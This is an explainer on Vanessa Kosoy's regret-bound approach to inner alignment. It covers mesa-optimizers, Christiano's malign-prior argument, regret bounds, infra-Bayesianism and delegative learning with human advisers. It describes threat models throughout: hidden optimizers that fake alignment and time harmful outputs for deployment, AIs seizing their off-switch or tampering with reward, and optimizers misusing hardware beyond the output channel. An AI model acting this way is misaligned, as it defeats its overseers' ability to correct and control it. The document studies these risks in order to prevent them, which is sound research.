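# Vanessa Kosoy's regret-bound approach to inner alignment and malign priors

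## Background: hidden optimizers, malign priors and regret

Vanessa Kosoy's regret-bound approach is part of the theory of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It concerns learning algorithms with a proven limit on how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour. Kosoy argues that such an algorithm leaves little room for a hidden optimizer with its own goals, provided the algorithm's starting assumptions give such optimizers no advantage. Kosoy developed the argument in posts and comments on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

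Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, a small group that works on what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) she gives its aim as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers prove, within a model, that a particular AI design is aligned. She compares this to a security proof in cryptography, which can't protect a user who picks a birthday as a password but does narrow the question to whether the assumptions hold. The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment, favours the simple ones and takes the actions with the highest expected utility. No real computer can run AIXI, and it isn't guaranteed to do well in any particular world. Much of the agenda aims to fix those two problems, and in 2023 Kosoy thought most of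 the work still lay ahead.

### Optimizers inside trained systems

Engineers train a neural network by choosing an objective and running an algorithm that searches for parameters that score well on it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when this search finds a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Nobody chooses the mesa-objective. Training selects for good performance on the training data, and several different objectives may perform equally well there.

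Their toy example is an agent trained to navigate mazes and rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and the agent may learn either objective. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent with the second objective will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained system pursue its training objective. Choosing a training objective that matches what the designers want is a separate problem, called outer alignment. Hubinger and colleagues consider one of the most dangerous cases to be a mesa-optimizer capable enough to behave as if it were aligned when it is not. Good behaviour in training would then be no evidence of a good objective, which is one reason to want a theorem.

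### The malign-prior argument

An optimizer can also enter through a learner's hypotheses, which are candidate models of the environment. The learner's prior is the set of weights it gives these hypotheses before it has any data. As observations come in, the learner shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them.

AIXI uses the Solomonoff prior, also known as the universal prior, in which the hypotheses are computer programs. As Mark Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, each program that prints a string of symbols gets a weight proportional to

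2^(−K),

where K is the length of the program in bits. The probability of a string is the total weight of all the programs that print it. To predict the next bit after 0101, one compares the total for 01010 with the total for 01011. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than its rival starts with 1,024 times as much. Running time costs nothing at all. A short program that simulates an entire universe for billions of years outweighs a slightly longer one that finishes in a second.

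In a 2016 blog post the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior is open to manipulation from inside its own hypotheses. In Xu's exposition the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent agents evolve. Xu's stand-in for such a universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Hobbyists have written it in as little as 6 bytes. Xu guesses 8 more bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads off an output, and puts the plausible total anywhere from 10 to 1,000 bytes.
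2. The agents study their physics, discover that it is simple, and realize that their universe must carry weight in the Solomonoff prior. They can also reason about which features of their universe a short program would read as its output, such as one particular cell sampled at regular intervals, and take control of those features.
3. They work out which predictions matter to them. Accuracy about lifeless universes gains them nothing, so they concentrate on places where somebody uses the prior to make an important decision. They also favour users whose version of the prior suits them, since a program's length depends on the programming language and their universe will be unusually short in some languages. Xu guesses that this second kind of selectivity boosts their weight by a factor of a million to a billion, and that ignoring unimportant decisions adds another factor of a thousand.
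4. For the users they care about, the agents simulate the user's world and output accurate predictions. Their program then keeps its weight as the data accumulate.
5. When a decision worth influencing comes up, they output whatever will lead the user to act as they wish. If the user is asking which program to run next, the prediction may point to a program that serves the agents.

A model that goes through an alien universe could be shorter than a direct model of the user's own. Xu compares this to a programming language so clumsy that the shortest way to write nearly anything in it is to call an ordinary Python interpreter. A direct model has to specify our universe and then pick out, say, the keystrokes of one person in it, and that second part may be very long. Xu estimates that the observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so even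 1,000 bytes to specify a universe with agents is small by comparison.

An obvious objection is that a program that predicts accurately for a while and then switches to false predictions should be longer than one that is always accurate, so the accurate one should get more weight. Xu answers that the program contains only physics and a starting state. The agents who evolve there come up with the switch themselves, so it adds nothing to the program's length. This answers the objection, but the argument still depends heavily on the claim that such agents would evolve and would care about strangers' predictions.

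A malign hypothesis predicts well for a time but contains an agent that shapes the predictions to steer the learner. A malign prior gives such hypotheses enough weight to influence what the learner does. Writers on the subject call this steering an acausal attack because no signal or physical contact links the agent to the learner. The agent may exist only in a hypothetical world, and it affects the learner solely because the learner calculates that this world might be simulating it.

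### How far researchers accept the argument

Christiano later conceded that his original post was unclear and retold its argument as a story, in a discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, which disputes the post. In the story, a very old civilization finds that its physics amounts to a tiny Turing machine (an idealized computer) with 22 states. It suspects that it lives inside somebody's universal prior and spends a small fraction of its resources on influencing that person. A critic replied that the civilization can't learn which of its physical states produce output. If there are 80 instructions, and each might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80 equally likely possibilities, and intelligence doesn't help the civilization guess among them. Christiano accepted the mathematics but denied that it undermines his argument. He said the civilization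 can act on many possible channels at once, whereas an honest hypothesis has to specify one arbitrary camera on one planet that nobody designed to be easy to find. The dispute is over which of two descriptions is shorter, and neither side could write out either one.

David Matolcsi (2024) thinks the focus on Solomonoff is a distraction. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, he calls that part "not particularly load-bearing" and replaces it with a story about an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity asks it whether the President will look back with approval on a war with neighbouring aliens, or on giving in to their demands. War is the better choice by any ordinary calculation. But the Oracle calculates that simulations of such moments take few resources to run and could vastly outnumber the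 real ones, so it is probably in a simulation. It also calculates that the aliens' values are more common across possible civilizations than human values are, so the simulators probably want the aliens to win and will show it an approving President only if it recommends surrender. It therefore predicts that the President will approve of surrendering.

In this version, the simulations outweigh the real world because there are so many of them. In Christiano's, a single simulation can be enough if a short program can specify its location. Matolcsi attributes the problem mostly to asking for probabilities at all. A choice in the real world affects far more than the same choice in a small simulation, so someone who weighs outcomes by their importance would mostly act as if the world were real. Matolcsi also admits that this probably won't matter in practice for some time. In a review of Xu's post,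 Kosoy says the danger extends well beyond Solomonoff's prior.

Cole Wyeth long held that if the universal prior gives serious weight to living in a simulation, then so should we, and there is no real attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes how conversations with Kosoy, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and above all Sam Eisenstat changed his view. He was persuaded because nothing in the Solomonoff prior reflects the fact that its user is a brain or a computer somewhere in the world. The prior makes no distinction between such a user's data and data from the inside of a star. A benign hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a thinking being's sensors. The attackers' hypothesis avoids most of these extra bits, because attackers simulate only decision-makers.

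Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The attackers' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have spare computing power. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rival attackers who have different goals. The victim must be able to reason about all this. The attackers' hypothesis also loses weight each time they might have intervened but did not. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw and that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

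One exchange in the replies to Wyeth bears directly on Kosoy's project. A commenter proposed a computable variant of Solomonoff's method, restricted to programs below a fixed length and running time, and pointed out that it has an error bound. Its total prediction error over all the data it will ever see exceeds that of any single program in its range by at most about that program's length in bits. Another commenter objected that a mesa-optimizer would easily satisfy the same bound. It could predict well on nearly every occasion and save its few deliberate errors for the moments when they were most useful to it. This commenter suggested paying $400 for a post explaining why prediction-error bounds rule out mesa-optimizers. The objection is a good one, because a limit on total error still allows a few errors at any time.

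### Regret

Kosoy works with a different quantity, which measures the cost of bad actions where the commenters were counting bad predictions. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition. An agent follows a policy π, a rule that selects an action on the basis of what it has observed so far, in an environment μ. Write EU(π, μ) for the expected utility of that policy there and EU*(μ) for the highest expected utility that any policy could reach in the same environment. The agent's regret is the difference:

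Reg(π, μ) = EU*(μ) − EU(π, μ).

The best policy for μ is the one an agent would follow if it already knew μ, so a learner nearly always has some regret. It has to spend time finding out where it is. For a learner with a prior ζ, which gives each environment μ a weight ζ(μ), Bayesian regret is the weighted average

BReg(π, ζ) = Σ ζ(μ) · Reg(π, μ),

with the sum running over all the environments in the prior. A regret bound is a theorem that limits regret for every environment in some class, or on average over a prior. What one usually wants from it is that total regret grows more slowly than time, so that the loss per round shrinks towards zero. Kosoy treats this as the formal meaning of "the agent learns the environment".

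*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* describes the learner as a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. Suppose one lever yields a seed 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the bird thinks each lever is equally likely to be the better one. Each step on the worse lever yields 0.6 fewer seeds on average than a step on the better one. The bird tests the left lever a few times. If more than half of the tests yield a seed, it stays with the left lever for good. Otherwise, it switches to the right lever.

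Take a bird with 100 rounds that makes 5 tests. If the left lever is the worse one, the tests cost 5 × 0.6 = 3 seeds; if it is the better one they cost nothing, so the average is 1.5. The tests point to the wrong lever with probability 5.8%, and in that case the bird loses 0.6 seeds in each of the remaining 95 rounds, which adds about 3.3. Its Bayesian regret is 4.8 seeds. With more rounds ahead of it, the bird can afford more tests:

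| Rounds | Tests | Chance of settling on the wrong lever | Bayesian regret, in seeds | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.8% | 4.8 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1.2% | 10.2 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 0.10% | 12.1 | 0.0012 |

When the number of rounds goes up a hundredfold, total regret goes up only about two and a half times. A bird that always stopped after 5 tests would do much worse, losing about 349 seeds over 10,000 rounds. Its regret per round would never fall below about 0.035, because no later experience could correct an unlucky start.

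The good result depends on two assumptions. The first is that no lever is a trap, meaning an action or event that does irreversible damage, so that learning from it comes too late. The second is realizability, which means that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Kosoy does not expect realizability to hold outside toy examples. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that the real world is too complex for any of a learner's hypotheses to describe exactly, and that without realizability, ordinary Bayesian reasoning has no guarantees unless one makes other strong assumptions about the environment.

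## How a regret bound is meant to rule out hidden optimizers

Suppose that a learner does have a regret bound. Kosoy's argument against hidden optimizers is then short:

1. The designers choose an objective on which anything they want to prevent scores badly.
2. A hidden optimizer that works against this objective lowers the learner's score.
3. The regret bound limits how far the learner's score can fall short of the best possible one.
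4. The bound therefore limits how much damage a hidden optimizer can do.

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, gives the example of an AI that might seize control of its off-switch. If seizing the switch scores badly enough, doing so would violate the bound. Proving the bound therefore also proves that the AI won't seize the switch, even if switches never appear in the proof.

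The score has to cover everything the system does, including after deployment. In the research agenda *Learning Theory*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) names a hidden optimizer as one possible reason why a model does well on its training loss but acts unsafely in a different setting. Kosoy's bounds mostly concern online learning, where the learner never stops learning and every action counts towards its regret.

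How much room does a bound leave? Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, restates a standard result for bandits, which are problems like the bird's choice between levers (here called "arms"). The algorithm, called UCB, takes each arm's average reward so far and adds a bonus that shrinks the more often it has tried that arm. It then picks the arm with the highest total. With k arms, N rounds and rewards between −1 and +1, its expected regret is at most

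8√(kN ln N) + 3k.

For two arms, the regret bound is about 3,440 points over 10,000 rounds and 42,060 over a million. The learner can lose at most 2 points per round, so the bound would allow a saboteur inside the algorithm to ruin 17% of the rounds in the shorter run but only 2% in the longer one. UCB is far too simple to contain a saboteur, but the same arithmetic would apply to a learner that did contain one.

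A regret bound also handles well-timed errors better than the prediction-error bound that came up in the replies to Wyeth, which ignores how much is at stake in each prediction. Regret measures the reward lost to an error, so sabotage at an important moment uses up more of the total regret the bound permits. The bound still permits some loss, so where one decision can do irreversible damage, the learner needs further protection, such as asking a person for help.

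The prior matters because many of these bounds limit Bayesian regret, which is an average. Regret is never negative, so for any environment μ in the prior

Reg(π, μ) ≤ BReg(π, ζ) / ζ(μ).

If the true environment has a thousandth of the prior's weight, a Bayesian regret of 5 points guarantees only that the learner loses at most 5,000 points in the real world. Such a weak guarantee is dangerous when the prior is malign. If simulated worlds hold most of the weight, a learner can do very well on average by pleasing the simulators while doing badly in the real world.

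Even with a good prior, the argument depends on four more assumptions: that every hidden optimizer is part of a hypothesis, that capable learners satisfy regret bounds, that the learner's hypotheses cover the truth, and that the computation affects the world only through its outputs.

### Where a hidden optimizer could sit

Model-based AI systems learn a model of the environment and then compute a policy from it. Kosoy suspects that computing the policy can't create a mesa-optimizer, because it involves only control (working out good actions for a given model) and no learning. Any mesa-optimizer would then have to come from the model, which means it would be inside a hypothesis.

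Kosoy argued that even in a program that only updates a list of numbers, one for each hypothesis, inner misalignment shows up as malign hypotheses in the prior. She was disagreeing with Byrnes, who had suggested that such a program contains nothing that could be "trying" to do anything. If she is right, designers can deal with mesa-optimizers by choosing a better prior.

Modern systems don't always separate learning from control. In model-free reinforcement learning, a system improves its policy by trial and error, without a model of its environment. If a system uses this method to find a policy for a given hypothesis, it is also learning during control. Kosoy responds by counting the value function, the system's learned estimates of future reward, as part of the hypothesis. This preserves the claim by widening the meaning of "hypothesis", but it also makes the prior harder to design, because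 a prior over environments no longer covers every place where an optimizer could arise.

A commenter on Kosoy's shortform thread suggested that a mesa-optimizer might instead sit in the procedure that updates the hypotheses. The commenter argued that a brute-force search through all hypotheses is too simple to hide an optimizer, but a realistic AI would use complicated shortcuts that could contain part or all of one. The optimizer could then favour hypotheses that model the human slightly wrongly, in just the ways that change what the AI does. The commenter thought this was better understood as a failure of alignment than as a failure of capability, even though the AI has done its updating badly.

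Kosoy denied that the AI would run on such shortcuts. She expects it to use an algorithm that is mathematically proved, or "at least conjectured", to converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability. She cited as precedents support vector machines, a standard method of classifying data, and some reinforcement learning algorithms for small environments. The commenter was satisfied, but the reply works only if someone finds such an algorithm for a system as capable as the one the commenter had in mind. If someone does, it matters much less where an optimizer might be hidden.

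### Do capable learners obey regret bounds?

Byrnes doubts that anyone will prove a regret bound for a powerful learner without solving inner alignment first. One of his examples is an ontological crisis, in which an AI revises its picture of the world so thoroughly that its goal no longer refers to anything clear. If this ruins performance unless the algorithm has a special feature to prevent it, then no proof can cover algorithms that lack the feature, and a proof for those that have it must discuss the feature explicitly. Existing regret proofs look like ordinary statistics and discuss no such feature, so Byrnes felt that the solution had appeared without explanation.

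Kosoy answered with her comparison to cryptography, where a security proof covers every attack its model allows without listing any of them. She added that producing such proofs takes a lot of hard work and that the same will be true of AI. This is a fair answer to Byrnes's complaint that the argument looks too easy, but it doesn't address his other worry, that nobody may be able to prove a bound for the learners powerful enough to matter.

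Byrnes worries about this because he thinks understanding a new subject is a lot like playing a video game. A thinker has many possible moves, such as trying an analogy or testing whether a pattern generalizes, and often learns only much later which of them were wise. Byrnes concludes that an AI able to invent concepts at a human level needs what he calls "RL-on-thoughts", reinforcement learning that rewards the system for changes to its own world-model. To invent concepts at a superhuman level, it would probably set itself subgoals, plan ahead and learn which of its thoughts are useful. He argues that such a system would, by default, work out that controlling its off-switch helps it keep learning. The danger would then arise while the system was still building its hypotheses, before the question of how to use them safely came up.

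Kosoy agreed that learning requires this kind of active thinking, and said she was trying to formalize exactly that in Turing reinforcement learning, a setting where the agent's actions include running programs on an external computer. She disagreed that it invalidates her approach. She also objected to Byrnes's description of her as working on one class of algorithms, because she is working on a class of *desiderata*, the properties one wants an algorithm to have. A system that looks nothing like a Bayesian can still satisfy a Bayesian regret bound, and she gave Q-learning, a well-known model-free method, as a definite example.

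In the comments under the post, Kosoy went further and claimed that a reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't deserve to be called reasonable unless its Bayesian regret, relative to some natural prior, vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches 1. A γ near 1 means the agent gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present. She thinks deep reinforcement learning meets this regret condition too, and that researchers just don't know yet how to describe the right prior or the speed of convergence. As a lead, she cited work by Allen-Zhu and colleagues on what three-layer networks can learn.

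A network may well have vanishing regret for some natural prior, since deep learning succeeds at a great many tasks and something must explain that. But this isn't enough to support the argument, because that prior may still be malign, and nobody can check whether it is before describing it.

PreDCA is Kosoy's proposal for discarding malign hypotheses. In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Soto (2022) feared that it still leaves a massive search to prune by approximate methods, as many other alignment proposals do. Kosoy replied that she wants an algorithm with known guarantees, so researchers will have to either find out what guarantees deep learning has and modify it to get the ones they want, or invent a different algorithm. She called both routes challenging but was "cautiously optimistic", partly because an algorithm is easier to find when you know exactly which mathematical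 property it should have.

In 2018, Kosoy and a correspondent disagreed about whether an intelligent agent needs such guarantees. The correspondent proposed something closer to AIXI, with one well-chosen prior and no promise of good performance across a broad class of environments. The correspondent argued that evolution could produce an animal like that, because it tries many of the simple priors that exist and keeps those that suit our world.

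Kosoy thought that if a theory makes an agent's success in our world a coincidence, the theory has missed part of what intelligence is. She also noted that Bayesian agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds because of what she calls Bayesian paranoia. An agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell will never lift the arm, so it will never learn that nothing happens. Such an agent can be optimal on average over its prior and still be useless in our world. She suspects that some optimism is part of rationality, and noted that the scientists who first experimented with electricity and magnetism didn't know enough physics to rule out that their experiments would destroy the world.

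The correspondent partly agreed. In their view, it is no coincidence that evolution finds a good prior, but the fact that a simple prior works well in our universe at all needs explaining, at least for agents with limited computing power. They still didn't expect learning theory to directly produce an algorithm that one would be happy to trust with big decisions.

The paranoid hypothesis about the left arm resembles a malign one because it controls what the agent does through a threat that the agent never tests. An agent with a good prior for our world would give it little weight, so the fixed-prior approach could work, but only if we get the prior right in advance. A regret bound over a broad class forces the agent to test such threats, which is an advantage as long as they are false.

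### Worlds too large for any hypothesis

The complexity of the real world is one obstacle to realizability. Another is that an agent is part of the world it is trying to model, so an exact hypothesis would have to describe the computer that is evaluating it.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, replaces exact descriptions of the world with incomplete ones. A hypothesis becomes a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis might be that every odd-numbered bit is zero. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give that claim probability 1, whatever they predict about the even bits. It can therefore be true when the even bits follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to compute. Total ignorance is the set of all distributions.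 Since the agent doesn't know which member of the set is right, it plans for the worst one.

The value of this depends largely on incomplete hypotheses being easier to learn from than no hypotheses at all. Kosoy gave a simple example to show that they are. An agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives a reward that depends only on that number.

- If the agent knows that the reward is a polynomial of degree at most d, learning is easy. It tries d + 1 numbers, works out the whole curve and goes to the top. For a parabola, three tries are enough.
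- If the agent knows nothing about the shape of the curve, learning is impossible. Each try reveals the reward at one point and nowhere else, and the best number may be one it never tries.
- If the agent knows only that the reward never falls below some unknown polynomial of degree at most d, it can't hope to find the best number. It can aim for a reward at least as high as the peak of the best lower bound that holds.

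In the last case, the real curve can be arbitrarily jagged. Suppose it has a narrow spike to 0.95 somewhere and stays above a parabola that peaks at 0.7. The agent has to reach 0.7 but may miss the spike.

Kosoy's algorithm for this case is optimistic. On each round, it considers the lower bounds that fit the rewards so far, picks the one with the highest peak, and tries the number at that peak. If the reward is at least as high as the peak, the agent has done at least as well as the true lower bound guarantees. If the reward falls short, the agent has ruled out the bound it picked. Kosoy hadn't worked out how fast the algorithm converges but expected it to be fast when d is low.

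In another model, Kosoy could put an exact limit on the number of mistakes. The hypotheses lie in a vector space, and each disappointing reward confines the surviving ones to a space with at least one fewer dimension, so an agent that starts with D dimensions can make at most D mistakes. This is the most encouraging mathematical result in the discussion for ruling out hidden optimizers, because a hypothesis that leads the agent to expect a reward it doesn't get is eliminated after one round, along with others.

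A small number of dimensions doesn't always help, however. Kosoy also considered arms and hypotheses that are points on a sphere, where hypothesis h guarantees a reward of at least h·a from arm a. This number is 1 if the two points coincide and falls as they move apart. If an adversary gives a reward of 1 − ε for every arm except those very close to the true h, each try rules out only the hypotheses within about √(2ε) of the chosen arm. Covering a d-dimensional sphere takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) such patches. With d = 20, getting ten times closer to the guaranteed reward takes about ten billion times as many rounds.

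So a useful bound depends on hypotheses with the right structure, and Kosoy's thesis identifies some. It deals with a generalization of linear bandits, in which an arm's expected reward is a linear function of a list of D features. For ordinary linear bandits, Dani, Hayes and Kakade had already proved that regret grows roughly as D√N, even with infinitely many arms. In the thesis, each arm x has a fixed but unknown convex set K(x) of distributions over outcomes, and on every round an adversary picks one distribution from the set. The agent can guarantee itself an average reward of

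V = max over x of the minimum expected reward over K(x),

and its regret over N rounds is N·V minus the total reward it expects to collect. Kosoy gives an algorithm, IUCB, that applies UCB's optimism to this game, and proves an upper limit on its regret for certain natural classes of hypotheses. She also proves lower limits for some special cases, which show how much regret no algorithm could avoid there. Kosoy values the result mainly because it adds to the understanding of infra-Bayesian regret bounds and strengthens the case that the theory is viable. Appel and Kosoy have since taken up more general decision problems of this kind in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

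These theorems don't require realizability in its strict form, though one of the incomplete hypotheses still has to be true. The problems are also very different from those facing an AI acting in the world, because in a bandit the agent's actions in one round don't change which arms it has in the next. Byrnes worried that infra-Bayesianism might require too much computation in practice and preferred an approach modelled on prediction markets, where each trader bets only on what it knows about. Kosoy replied that the market approach covers passive forecasting and that it isn't clear how to apply it to an agent that acts. She saw no reason to think infra-Bayesianism would be harder to compute, and noted that it has efficient algorithms in some simple cases.

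The weaker assumption does limit the argument about hidden optimizers, because infra-Bayesian regret compares the agent with what it could guarantee in the worst case, and the world is often better than that. In the example with the spike, an optimizer that held the reward at 0.7 when 0.95 was available would lower the agent's reward by 0.25 every round without adding to its regret. An optimizer could withhold more reward in this way if the true hypothesis were vaguer.

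### Effects outside the output channel

An agent's regret depends only on its policy and its environment. Two programs that choose the same actions in the same environment therefore have the same regret, even if one of them also exploits a bug in the operating system to send messages over the internet, or switches its memory on and off in a pattern that emits radio signals. Neither counts as an action in the theorem, which assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's output through its intended channel. If that assumption is false, the bound may be false too, and a proof that relies on the assumption gives no protection.

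Kosoy calls this danger "non-Cartesian daemons". "Daemon" is an older word for a hidden optimizer, and a Cartesian agent, named after Descartes, thinks outside the physical world and affects it only through the actions it chooses. She suggests that one could, in principle, run the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. An optimizer inside the computation would then have little chance of using the hardware for its own ends, but this kind of encryption is extremely slow.

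Kosoy sketched a less demanding defence in her exchange with the commenter who asked about updating procedures. It assumes that the AI's core is too weak to attack the machine by itself and has to run other programs on an outside computer to do anything dangerous. An attack would then be a harmful side effect of the agent's choice to run a program, and the agent can have beliefs about such side effects as it can about any others. The designers would give it a prior on which the vast majority of programs are harmless. The prior has to be optimistic enough that the agent is willing to run programs, but pessimistic enough that it avoids running one that takes over the machine. Kosoy hopes that ordinary security work on the computer will widen the range of priors that meet both conditions.

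## When one mistake is too many: asking a person for help

A learner can be right almost all the time and still make one fatal mistake. Suppose it has two hypotheses, the true one with weight 1/9 and a malign one with weight 8/9. Both make definite predictions, and they agree until step T, when the malign hypothesis predicts something false. At each step, the learner picks a hypothesis at random according to the weights and makes that hypothesis's prediction.

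Before step T, the learner is always right. At step T, it errs with probability 8/9. The true outcome then refutes the malign hypothesis, so the learner never errs again. A standard score for such a learner is log loss, which is −ln p if the learner gave probability p to what actually happened. The loss here is zero at every step except step T, where it is

−ln(1/9) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

Over a million steps, that averages about two millionths per step. Totals this small are normal, because error bounds for Bayesian prediction tend to grow only with the logarithm of one over the prior weight of the true hypothesis, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda note in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021).

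Now suppose the learner earns one point per step, and an error at step 1,000 is a trap that ends all further reward. On average the learner loses 8/9 of the remaining 999,000 points, or 888,000, so its regret is very large even though its prediction error is tiny.

A regret bound would rule out this learner, but traps make regret bounds impossible without a further assumption. Kosoy shows this with two environments. In one, action a earns a point every round, but a single use of action b traps the agent in a state that never gives any reward. In the other, the actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to start with one action or the other, so in at least one environment its first move traps it with probability at least 1/2.

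Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and not counting damage from earlier episodes as regret in later ones. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for very general environments explore at random, and so eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is fine for a video game but not for surgery or flying a spaceship.

### Which systems a single error can ruin

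Kosoy has sorted AI systems into classes by how many ways a hidden optimizer could attack through them. The main ones are:

| Class | Kind of system | Example | Possible attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Sees only artificial data unrelated to the real world | Learning Go by self-play | Almost none |
| III | Few possible outputs, and the same kind of data in training and deployment | Telling cats from dogs | Misusing the hardware |
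| IV | Not an agent, but has many possible outputs or meets new kinds of data after training | A language model | Misusing the hardware, or a well-timed harmful output |
| V | An agent | Trading on the stock market | All of these, and the system's own goal may differ from ours |

New kinds of data matter because an optimizer can use them to tell that training is over. The number of possible outputs matters because a large set can include a single output that does serious harm, which an optimizer could produce at random once in a million predictions. That output would have only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 training predictions, but it would almost certainly appear in ten million predictions during deployment. A system that can only answer "cat" or "dog" has no single output harmful enough for this to work.

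Kosoy reserves classes 0 and I for systems that rule out even stranger attacks, such as one by an optimizer that infers facts about our universe from the system's past actions. She describes alignment as the problem of designing agents as hard to attack as the systems in these classes.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that traps deserve so much attention. He thought an AI was extremely unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried much more about an AI that works against us and causes one on purpose. Kosoy replied that most intentional catastrophes can also be seen as the result of ignorance. When a malign hypothesis steers a learner into a trap, the agent inside the hypothesis acts on purpose, but the learner has a false belief about what will happen. An AI that tampers with its own reward signal may likewise not know that the signal stops reflecting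 what its designers want. The main exception she allows is an optimizer that attacks the hardware directly.

I think this reply is important to the whole approach, because ignorance has a remedy that doesn't require finding the hidden optimizer.

If plausible hypotheses disagree about what to do, the learner can ask a person. In the example with weights 1/9 and 8/9, the answer to one question at step T would refute the malign hypothesis before it did any harm.

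### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy turned this idea into a theorem. On each round, the agent either acts or delegates the choice to an adviser. If it delegates, it sees what the adviser did and what happened next. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. The adviser must meet two conditions in every situation:

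- The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- The adviser has at least some small fixed chance of taking an action that is best in the long run.

An adviser can meet both conditions and still be bad at the task. If no action is dangerous, even an adviser who acts at random meets them, so an agent that always delegated to that adviser could have very high regret.

The algorithm picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would have some chance of taking that action under every hypothesis still being considered. If the chance is zero under even one of them, it delegates to the adviser. It also drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold, since otherwise a very improbable hypothesis could keep it delegating forever.

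This keeps the agent out of traps as long as the true hypothesis is still under consideration, because the adviser might take any action that passes the check, and the adviser never enters traps. Each delegation also gives the agent at least a certain amount of information about which hypothesis is true. The agent starts with only ln N units of uncertainty, so it can't keep delegating at the same rate.

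Let H be 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of rounds the agent cares about. Kosoy's upper bound on regret per round shrinks like H^(−1/4), and the bound on the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). If H grows ten thousandfold, the first bound falls to a tenth and the second rises only tenfold. But both bounds also grow slightly faster than N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so a hundred times as many hypotheses makes them over a thousand times larger. The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions, and it assumes the person never enters a trap, which no real person could promise.

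Shah also objected that the agent needs the right hypotheses to begin with, which he thought was probably the main difficulty. He added that an adviser might fail to realize that a complicated gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. He asked whether the method was any safer than having a person review all the AI's actions.

Kosoy agreed that the current version is more or less a form of review that takes less work. She expects the adviser to avoid plans they don't understand, which would stop the AI from carrying out such plans too. To keep this from being too restrictive, the adviser could write their reasoning in a diary before acting on a complicated plan, and the AI would have to justify its own plans there in terms the adviser might have used. Kosoy thinks the diary is not enough by itself, because the AI could write down every argument for a plan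 and none against it. She also argued that any AI clever enough to be dangerous must model people anyway, so including the adviser in its hypotheses adds little difficulty.

### Imitating a person

Cohen and colleagues apply the same remedy to an AI that imitates a person, whom they call the demonstrator. The AI's hypotheses are models of the demonstrator. It takes a model seriously if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

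The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each of them 0.5. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. If the models are certain of different actions, it always asks.

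In a toy experiment, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client wants a recommendation on only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

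The theorems assume that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly. If that model has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w it is always among those that the imitator takes seriously. Write θ for the probability of asking at a given step and |A| for the number of actions. The expected total of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

The total is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often. A further theorem shows that an event that is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts is also unlikely when the imitator acts. It applies to catastrophes without anyone having to list them.

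The numbers are much less encouraging. With two actions, w = 1/9 and α = 0.001, the limit on the total of θ³ is 456 billion, even though a single question could be enough in this case. With the same values, the theorem about unlikely events gives no useful bound, even over a single step, unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below roughly 10^(−3,300). Since α must be smaller than w, the limit on the total of θ³ grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

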